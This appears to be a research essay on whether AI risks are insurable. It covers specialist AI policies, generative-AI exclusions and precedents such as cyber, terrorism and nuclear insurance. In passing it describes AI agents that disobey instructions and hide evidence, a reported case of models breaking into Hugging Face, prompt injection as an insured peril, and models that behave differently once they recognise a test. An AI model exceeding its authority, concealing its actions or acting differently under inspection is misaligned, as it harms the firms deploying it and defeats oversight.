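| Peril | Kind of loss | Random | Assessable | Independent | Limited | Affordable | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
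| Hallucination | Accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model drift | Accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Accident | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Attacker runs up a firm's AI bill | Misuse | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Agent open to prompt injection by design | Misuse | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Staff use AI without permission | Mostly accident | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
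| Company exaggerates its use of AI | None of the three | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Accidents get the best ratings in the table, but hallucination gets some of its good ratings only because insurers already cover it. Leung and colleagues rate its price as feasible because several insurers quote one, and its maximum loss as limited because contracts have limits. Any risk would pass both tests once an insurer sold a policy for it, so the table is weak evidence that insurers choose risks by the conditions. The full marks for drift are also generous, since a new kind of payment fraud could make many banks' detection models less accurate in the same month.

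The mark for unapproved use by staff is too harsh. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot that the employer, the policyholder, has banned acts deliberately but seldom means to cause a loss. Employers can insure against theft by their staff, so an employee's intent should not rule out cover for unapproved AI use.

Insurers offer misuse cover to victims. The study found affirmative cover for prompt injection at Munich Re, Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, among others. Under an ordinary cyber policy, the same attack could lead to a dispute over whether tricking a model counts as unauthorised access to a computer. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo found that cyber insurance may cover a phishing attack that uses AI, but does not cover liability for a model's false or infringing output. Testudo sells cover for that gap, so it has an interest in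 the finding.

Deepfake cover may not replace money stolen through a deepfake. In December 2025 Coalition announced an addition to its cyber policies that pays for responding to a deepfake. Whether an insurer also replaces money sent to the fraudsters usually depends on the wording of a crime policy, and it is unsettled whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under such policies. A firm that lost $25 million to a deepfake fraud, as Arup did, could therefore have deepfake cover and still bear most of the loss.

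Misalignment is not one of the eight perils. The closest match in the full matrix is "rogue agents", since agents whose goals an attacker has hijacked are listed separately. Five sellers are coded as affirmatively covering it: Armilla, AIUC, Testudo, Coalition and Apollo ibott (a Lloyd's syndicate that insures autonomous systems). Three exclusions remove cover for it, two from Berkley and one used by insurers of architects and engineers. It is unclear whether technology liability and directors' policies cover it.

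This is more cover than we would expect from the classical conditions for the kind of loss that is hardest to measure. But the coders accepted broad phrases such as "AI agent failure", so the five codes do not show that five insurers have considered an agent that breaks its instructions and hides the evidence. The modest policy limits also make the cover less surprising, since an insurer can risk up to $50 million on one deployer's agents without covering a catastrophe at the developer.

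### What the specialist policies cover

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which sell and manage policies while insurers provide the capital to pay claims. Their policies and those of the larger companies differ in what triggers a payment.

| Seller | What it covers | Main kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performing below an agreed level | Accident |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucination, agent failure, regulatory violations | Accident, perhaps misalignment |
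| AIUC | Hallucination, data leaks and infringement by AI agents | Accident and misuse, perhaps misalignment |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Accident, perhaps misalignment |
| CFC | AI losses within seven of its existing product lines | Varies by line |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Misuse and accident |
| Coalition | Deepfake response and AI-related cyber incidents | Mainly misuse |

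Several of these designs address conditions of insurability that AI risks do not easily meet. Munich Re's agreed level of performance makes the probability of a loss easier to calculate. AIUC ties its insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, so it learns something about a customer's precautions before covering it. Testudo's policy is claims-made, meaning it covers claims brought while the policy is in force. The insurer therefore does not have to wait years to learn whether an old policy will produce new lawsuits.

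Testudo's founders told S&P Global that they can quote a price within an hour, using broad facts about the customer's business, its application and the provider of its underlying model. That leaves little time to find out how careful the customer is, but asking about the provider helps Testudo see how many policyholders depend on each model.

AXA XL's clause, introduced in October 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. CSIS points out that this excludes the customers most likely to need the cover. The restriction follows from the conditions for insurability, because AXA XL can ask a company about the training data and testing of the company's own model, while a ChatGPT user knows little about either.

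CFC instead wrote AI cover into its existing products in June 2026. A customer whose ordinary professional policy explicitly covers AI errors has less reason to worry that two insurers will each say the other should pay. Smaller firms also have new options. HSB, a Munich Re company, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March, and Cowbell announced its agent policy in November.

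Policy wording still varies from seller to seller. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that this makes the products more complicated for customers, and it calls on industry bodies and large reinsurers to publish model policy wording.

### What the exclusions remove

Most American businesses encounter AI exclusions in their commercial general liability policy, which pays when they injure others or damage others' property. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO exclusions for AI took effect in January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions.

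| Form | What it removes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a model trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses". The broadest form excludes any claim that arises out of such a model. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes a drawing made with AI that contains an error and contributes to a structural failure. Even if the project's staff had reviewed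 and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the loss arose from AI.

The definition may also miss some of the risks that worry insurers. Lyons illustrates their concern with a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Such a system only accepts or rejects parts and produces no text or images. A lawyer could call its verdict a "response", but the exclusion is less certain to apply to this shared fault than to the builder's estimate.

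W. R. Berkley's exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies is much wider. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS, so a claimant's accusation alone could remove cover. Absolute exclusions like this can also apply to chatbot statements, inadequate AI training or controls, and failure to spot AI content made by someone else, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*. One clause could therefore remove cover for Air Canada's wrong answer, an accountant deceived by a fake invoice, and the logistics firm's disobedient agent.

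Insurers are now addressing AI agents specifically. CSIS reports that ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By late August, cyber insurers were also adapting their policies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If a cyber or technology policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what an agent does with access the firm gave it.

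Much of this exposure is still silent, meaning that it falls under policies that were not priced for it. CSIS cites an AIUC report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that put the share at more than 90 per cent for AI agents. AIUC benefits if the figure alarms insurers and their customers, but it is consistent with how recently insurers began to address agents.

### How far the exclusions have spread

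More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, by CSIS's count. American insurers must usually file a new policy form with state regulators before using it. CSIS cites a report in *The Information* that by April regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

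*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reports figures from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. Insuraviews found an approval rate of only a little over 41 per cent in early 2026, but a rejection rate below 1 per cent. The two approval rates cover different sets of filings, and they are compatible if most of the remaining requests in Insuraviews's set were still awaiting a decision. In that case regulators had approved at least 97 per cent of the requests they had decided. States that rejected exclusions gave reasons including overly broad language, poor definitions of generative AI and conflicts with state AI laws.

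Rosanes reports that by 31 July the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, with 2,369 in force. The records are counted by state, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states can account for 40 of them. Insuraviews attributed more than 60 per cent of generative AI exclusion filings to seven insurers.

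An insurer may use a form that is in force, but has not necessarily attached it to every policy. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", and AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. In directors' liability insurance, AI exclusions were not yet standard and were relatively easy to avoid, according to *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Nobody has published how many policies contain an AI exclusion.

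Insurers seem to be treating AI like other emerging liabilities, rather than singling it out because it could cause very large losses. About 40 per cent of the generative AI exclusions in the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a claim has used up the limit of another policy and so mainly cover large losses. In the same data, these policies accounted for about the same share of exclusion filings on all subjects, including chemicals, war and human trafficking.

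### Uninsurable, or sold separately?

An insurer might exclude AI losses because it cannot cover them at a workable price. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* reports that specialty insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, often decline risks from large language models because they consider these risks too unpredictable to price with confidence. CSIS also quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

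When ISO removed cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors from admitted (state-licensed) insurers. It did not search non-admitted insurers, which often take unusual risks first, so contractors may still be able to get cover there.

But an insurer can have good reason to exclude an insurable loss. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, of whom 200 use generative AI and have an expected AI loss of $2,000 a year each. If it cannot tell who they are, it must add $400 to every premium. The other 800 customers can then save $400 by moving to a competitor that excludes AI. The insurer can keep all of its customers by adopting the same exclusion and selling AI cover separately for $2,000 plus expenses.

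Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, makes a similar case in Carrier Management. He says that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse a customer altogether because the premium would not pay for the extra exposure. Some insurers both exclude and cover AI losses. Chubb has filed AI exclusions but takes part in a Google Cloud insurance programme that added AI cover in 2025. AXA is among the largest filers of generative AI exclusions, while its subsidiary AXA XL sells the clause for companies with their own models. These insurers evidently consider some AI losses insurable when they can choose the customer and the terms.

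Brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses, object more to exclusions too broad to apply predictably than to separate pricing for AI risks. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often just a new element in a familiar risk, and that nobody will be able to separate its contribution from the other causes of a loss. Studer accepted that an AI risk entirely new to insurers might exist, but he was not certain that one did.

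Marsh has a commercial interest in this view because its customers want broad cover. Studer's point about causes is still persuasive in the builder's case. General liability insurers have always paid for injuries that followed from a contractor's bad calculation, and the injury is no harder to price because software did part of the arithmetic. Doyle's point about claims is weaker, because few claims are reassuring about everyday errors but are almost no evidence about a fault that might strike thousands of firms once in a century.

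Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who handles insurance disputes, thinks competition will limit the exclusions. She told Carrier Management that aggressive wording could make a policy unattractive now that nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may charge extra premium instead. Insuraviews' presenters expect some exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and the insurer can audit. The second type would fit the classical conditions much better, because it would address hidden information while still covering some accidents.

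The strongest market evidence that an AI loss is uninsurable is the lack of any product for the combined losses from a provider's failure. Leung and colleagues found no such product, though they found eight that cover hallucination, which other policies exclude. They expect insurers to introduce special limits or exclusions for provider failures next. Such a clause would be better evidence about insurability than the current exclusions, because the policy would still cover the builder's bad estimate and exclude only the shared fault.

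## How did other risks that failed the conditions become insurable?

Insurers have often covered risks that fail one or more of the five conditions, so the conditions may look like a poor test. CSIS reports a version of this objection from two scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a separate AI market to develop as the cyber market did.

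Berliner treated insurability as a matter of degree that depends partly on the insurer. *Subjective determination of limits of insurability on the grounds of strategic planning* (Berliner and Bühlmann, 1986) tied the limits of insurability to an insurer's own plans. A full claim on a policy with a $200 million limit would bankrupt an insurer with $150 million in capital, but would cost an insurer with $20 billion only 1 per cent of its capital. The larger insurer might still refuse the policy if it already covered many firms that use the same AI model.

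A risk that fails a condition is hard to insure on ordinary terms, but other terms may work. Insurers can cover only part of the risk, share it among themselves or ask the government to bear the largest losses. They covered only part of cyber risk, relied on the government for the largest terrorism losses and combined all three approaches for nuclear power.

### Cyber risk

*Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) compares cyber losses with Berliner's nine criteria for insurability. In a database of 22,075 publicly reported business losses from 1971 to 2009, the researchers found 994 that involved information systems. The average loss was $40.5 million, but the median was only $1.9 million. A third of the total comes from one case in which criminals laundered $13.3 billion through a branch of the Bank of China, although the amount laundered is not necessarily the amount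 the bank lost.

The study found problems with independence, data and hidden information. Of the losses, 16.8 per cent were related to a loss at another firm. Insurers had few records, and new technology could make them misleading. Insurers also had trouble judging how well a customer protected itself. Each firm's security depended partly on other firms' precautions, which gave it less reason to pay for its own.

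Biener and colleagues were less worried about the size of losses, since a policy with a $50 million limit would have fully covered 92 per cent of the cases. But they measured losses at individual firms, and an insurer also needs to know what one event could cost across its portfolio. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through many companies' networks and cost insurers about $3 billion, according to Trout.

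The cyber insurance market grew anyway. Around 2013, only about 6 per cent of American companies and 10 per cent of European ones had cyber cover, and American premiums came to $1.3 billion a year. CyberCube's estimates of the CrowdStrike loss imply worldwide premiums of roughly $13 billion to $15 billion by 2024. According to CSIS, the market took about 20 years to become established after the first narrow policies appeared in the late 1990s. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers much of the claims data they had lacked.

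Trout argues that cyber insurers have priced large incidents fairly well. In 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims, below the usual target of 40 to 60 per cent. The share rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 but has since fallen back. He attributes the rise to unforeseen effects of the pandemic, such as the rushed move to remote work.

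The 2017 figure makes the cyber insurers look better than they should, because some of the largest NotPetya claims fell on property policies that did not mention cyber attacks. The drug company Merck and its property insurers went to court over about $1.4 billion. Governments had blamed the attack on Russia, so the insurers argued that their exclusion for acts of war applied. An appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

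Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. From 2020 Lloyd's of London phased in a rule that every policy must state whether it covers cyber losses. In 2022 it told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This requirement took effect with cyber policies that began or renewed from the end of March 2023. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurance is profitable partly because of exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Private insurers now cover ordinary cyber losses without a government programme, but they have left much of the catastrophic risk with their customers.

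### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. According to Trout, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times more per dollar of cover than before.

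Terrorism failed two conditions that insurers had not been checking. They had no good way to estimate the probability of an attack by people who choose their targets and methods, and one attack could cost more than they had prepared for. According to World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability*, insurers had concentrated on the probable maximum loss, the largest they could reasonably expect over a long period, but now had to consider the largest possible loss as well.

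The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) made the US government a backstop for terrorism losses. If the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and total losses are large enough, each insurer pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its yearly premiums in the affected lines, and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million, and the government would pay the other $800 million.

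TRIA brought insurers back into the market. The government charges them nothing in advance, though it can recover some of its costs later through surcharges on policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore calls the programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has increased moral hazard.

Britain had faced the same problem earlier. After Irish Republican Army bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism there. The government helped set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer that insurers own and the state backs.

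Neither programme made terrorism an ordinary risk. Insurers can now buy terrorism models, but Trout reports that underwriters doubt them and use them because they are better than nothing. Congress gave TRIA an expiry date, which it has repeatedly extended. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in October that industry representatives wanted another extension.

### Nuclear power

American utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Insurers would not provide enough of it because a severe accident could cost more than they could pay, and they had no past accidents from which to estimate its probability.

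The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a system that now divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, private insurers pay about the first $500 million. Nuclear operators together pay up to about $13 billion more, and each contributes no matter whose plant had the accident. The law caps the operators' liability at the total of these two layers and leaves any further cost to the government.

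The law also makes the operator responsible for the whole accident, whoever caused it. Otherwise the operator, the builder and the suppliers would each need cover for the same accident, and insurers would have to divide their capital among them. The insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the first layer. The operators own a separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants.

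The pool inspects each plant and adds a surcharge if it finds problems, and the surcharges match regulators' reports fairly well. Trout also cites a 1981 study which found that insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned study put the rate at one in 20,000, but a 1992 review found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This is encouraging for AI, because the insurers had data on very few accidents. But it doesn't show that they knew the accident rate. At one in 400, a hundred reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, and no American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979. Premiums also tend to include a charge for uncertainty, which would make the implied rate too high. So the insurers may have done well mainly by being cautious.

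The system has lasted almost 70 years, and its current authorisation runs to 2065. The government has made a modest profit, since no accident has reached its layer. Private insurers now keep more of the first layer's risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, but after inflation their pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957, and they have not taken over the higher layers.

### How far the precedents fit AI

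| | Cyber | Terrorism | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conditions that failed | Independence, calculable probability, little moral hazard | Calculable probability, limited maximum loss | Calculable probability, limited maximum loss |
| Repair | Low limits, exclusions and years of claims data | Government pays most of the largest losses | Insurer pool, shared industry layer, liability cap and government |
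| Result | Large private market with little catastrophe cover | Cover returned but still needs government | Stable cover with a small private layer |
| Closest AI loss | Misuse of a deployer's system | Catastrophic misuse | Catastrophe caused by a developer's model |

Cyber insurance is a good guide to insuring everyday AI misuse. Hackers change their methods, so insurers sell one-year policies and revise the terms at each renewal, and AI insurers can do the same. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both hit many companies at once, so cyber and AI losses differ less in how they spread than CSIS suggests. CSIS argues that a breach at one company does not automatically reach others with the same software, whereas a fault in a model can affect every firm that uses it.

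Time is a bigger difference, because AI insurers may not get 20 years to collect claims data on a technology that changes this fast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would be eightfold in a year. It nonetheless recommends excluding the losses that insurers cannot yet bear, as cyber insurers did. For AI, these would include losses from a model provider's failure. It describes cover with limits in the billions as achievable by 2030, given enough industry cooperation.

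Like people who misuse AI, terrorists adapt. But a bombing happens in one place, so an insurer can limit how many buildings it covers in a district, and officials can readily identify the event. If criminals used one prompt injection to steal $100,000 from each of 100,000 firms over six months, the losses would total $10 billion, but there might be no single event for the Treasury to certify.

How well the comparison with nuclear insurance holds depends on who buys the policy. CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This is a strong objection to a nuclear-style scheme for deployers, but a much weaker one for developers of the most capable models, because there are fewer of them than there are reactor operators.

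Misalignment has no close match among the three precedents, because none involves an insured product that may act against its owner. Hackers and terrorists attack the policyholder from outside, and a reactor has no aims of its own. Inspections helped nuclear insurers set their prices, but an AI insurer would learn less from them. A worn valve is just as worn after the inspection ends, while an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards.

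### Repairs proposed for AI

Leung and colleagues ask which condition each proposed arrangement would relax if a model provider failed. They expect the arrangements that need no new institution to come first. Providers already promise to cover some customers' legal claims, and firms can already use more than one provider. They expect mutuals to follow, then reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and finally a government backstop.

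CSIS recommends four measures to governments: an incident database, a working group on AI exclusions, a backstop for catastrophes, and licensed auditors. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the model for those auditors, funded the paper.

| Repair | Condition it mainly eases | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Several model providers | Independence | Backup suppliers |
| Incident database | Calculable probability | Aviation safety reports |
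| Independent audits | Little moral hazard | Fire and electrical safety checks |
| Industry mutual | Affordable premium | Nuclear operators' mutual |
| Reinsurance pool | Independence, affordable premium | Pool Re |
| Catastrophe bonds | Limited maximum loss | Hurricane bonds |
| Government backstop | Limited maximum loss | Price-Anderson Act, TRIA |

CSIS expects premiums to become adequate once data, audits and the backstop have dealt with the other problems. That is too optimistic for losses from a fault in a shared model, because none of its four recommendations would make those losses more independent of each other. In the earlier portfolio example, the cost of the capital needed to cover them made up more than two-thirds of the premium. The backstop would lower that cost only by moving part of the loss to the government.

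Using several providers does address independence. If two providers are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, a firm that relies on one of them loses about 88 hours a year. If the firm can switch between them and the outages are independent, it loses less than one hour. If the outages have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because both providers rent computers from the same cloud company, the firm loses about 27 hours.

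A backup is much less useful against wrong answers, because the firm has to notice an error before it can switch, and the second model may make the same error. Leung and colleagues add that the backup must be real, which a firm can show by testing the switch. An insurer also cannot spread its customers across many providers, because three account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

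### Better data, audits and wording

CSIS puts the incident database first because its other proposals would use the data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would collect voluntary reports of routine incidents through a system modeled on the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976. NASA's system removes identifying details, offers some protection from punishment to people who report, and receives tens of thousands of reports a year. CSIS would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

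Critics of insurers also support pooling loss data. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard incident reports, and in 2015 Biener and colleagues suggested a shared platform for data on cyber losses. Medical researchers have already pooled old malpractice claims, which helped reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get.

The main objection to an AI incident database is that its records would go out of date quickly. It would help most with frequent accidents and least with a rare fault in a model released last month. It would also need usage figures for each system, which are missing. CSIS argues that AI incident reports are safer to share than reports of software weaknesses because they give attackers nothing useful. This is true of a report that a chatbot invented a medical code, but criminals could use a detailed report of a successful prompt injection to repeat it.

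Audits give insurers information about risks they cannot observe themselves. Under the CSIS proposal, governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five such organisations in a trial from July 2027, and courts there will give their findings some weight in lawsuits. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that the owner of an approved system was not liable for the kinds of harm the audit covered. That would make liability cheaper to insure, but partly by leaving more of the cost with the people harmed.

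Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own auditors will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the auditors, and that both state measures forbid the auditors' staff to own shares in the companies they audit. These rules would help, but an auditor whose staff own no shares would still want to keep its client. The problem would be smaller if the insurer chose the auditor, because the insurer pays when an audit misses something.

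The working group would bring state insurance regulators together to review AI exclusions. CSIS wants it to recommend narrower wording, identify what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. This would not make any loss more insurable under the five conditions, but businesses would at least know what their policies cover. CSIS concedes that a deadline would prompt some insurers to exclude AI, as the Lloyd's rule prompted some to exclude cyber.

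### Mutuals, pools and bonds

Trout favours compulsory catastrophe cover only for the few developers of the most capable models. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks on infrastructure and harm from biological weapons. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

No private insurer is likely to offer $2 billion in coverage today, so Trout would have governments encourage the developers to form a mutual. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. If the developers refused, regulators could make insurers cover them jointly, as the nuclear pool does, probably at a higher price. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout (2024) says that compulsory insurance should accompany regulation and cannot fully replace it.

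The strongest objection is the small number of members. Insurers suggested to Trout that premiums would be 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, so five developers would together pay between $600 million and $1 billion a year. One full claim would use up two to three years of premiums, and a technique that defeated all five models could bring claims of $10 billion. The members would also judge the safety of their own products.

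Deployers could form mutuals too. Leung and colleagues think these would work best in industries where firms use AI in similar ways. Members would pay for small, frequent losses themselves and buy reinsurance for larger ones. But firms that use AI in similar ways may well choose the same model, and a fault in that model could then cause losses for most members at once.

A reinsurance pool would combine many insurers' AI losses. If one insurer's customers mostly use Claude and another's mostly use Gemini, sharing losses helps both. Sharing does little if every insurer's customers are already spread across the same three providers, because each insurer's portfolio then resembles the whole pool. Leung and colleagues also think it would be hard to decide who belongs to a pool for AI users when nearly every business uses AI. Pool Re also had the British government's backing, which a purely private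 pool would lack.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors place, say, $100 million in a trust and earn interest above the market rate. If a defined catastrophe happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims; otherwise the investors get it back. The insurer can be certain the money is there because the trust holds the full amount, but that money can't back any other risk. This makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market.

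The greater problem is defining the catastrophe. A bond that pays when a provider is down for 24 hours would pay nothing if the model kept running and gave bad medical advice for three months. Some economists hope that bond prices would reveal what investors know about AI catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives two reasons to doubt this: investors know much less than developers, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond.

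### Government as insurer of last resort

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop with layers like those for nuclear power, but not start it until loss data exist. It cites a sketch in which private insurers would cover about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions would cover the next layer. If the fund held $20 billion, a $40 billion loss would cost the government $19.5 billion. The law would have to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS warns that disputes like Merck's could otherwise delay the programme for years.

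*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues against waiting for a disaster. It estimates that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. Leung and colleagues doubt that governments will act before a large loss forces them to. Both terrorism programmes followed attacks, which supports their view, but Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act before any American nuclear plant had a serious accident.

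*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) states the main objection to state-backed compensation, which is that the public bears the losses while companies keep the profits. Companies that expect the government to pay may take risks they would otherwise avoid, and countries may compete to offer the weakest rules. The backstop could therefore change companies' behaviour even if no catastrophe occurred, which CSIS overlooks when it says the backstop would cost nothing in that case.

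Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that governments already bear much of this risk. They cannot credibly promise to abandon victims or let a vital industry collapse, so developers can expect some help even without a programme. He proposes that developers pay for this help in advance, through a fee for training any model above a certain size. The fee would rise with the estimated risk. Nuclear operators' fees for government cover, by contrast, depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not reduce them.

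To estimate the risk, the government would survey independent experts and the developers. It would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say. Answers that are more common than respondents predicted earn a bonus. For example, if 30 per cent of experts put the yearly chance of a disaster above 1 per cent, but respondents had expected only 15 per cent to say so, that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

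Developers would want to understate the risk because they pay the fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. He admits the method needs more testing. A deeper problem is that the method rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. The government would be basing the fee on their beliefs about a catastrophe that has never happened, which are weaker evidence than the inspections and operating records of nuclear plants.

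The fees would help pay for safety research that benefits every developer. Under Trout's matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million, but if one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several companies value, although developers could exploit it by secretly agreeing to support one another's projects.

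Trout acknowledges that governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks. No government would be left to pay after an existential catastrophe, though a fee set in advance might still discourage a developer from risking one.
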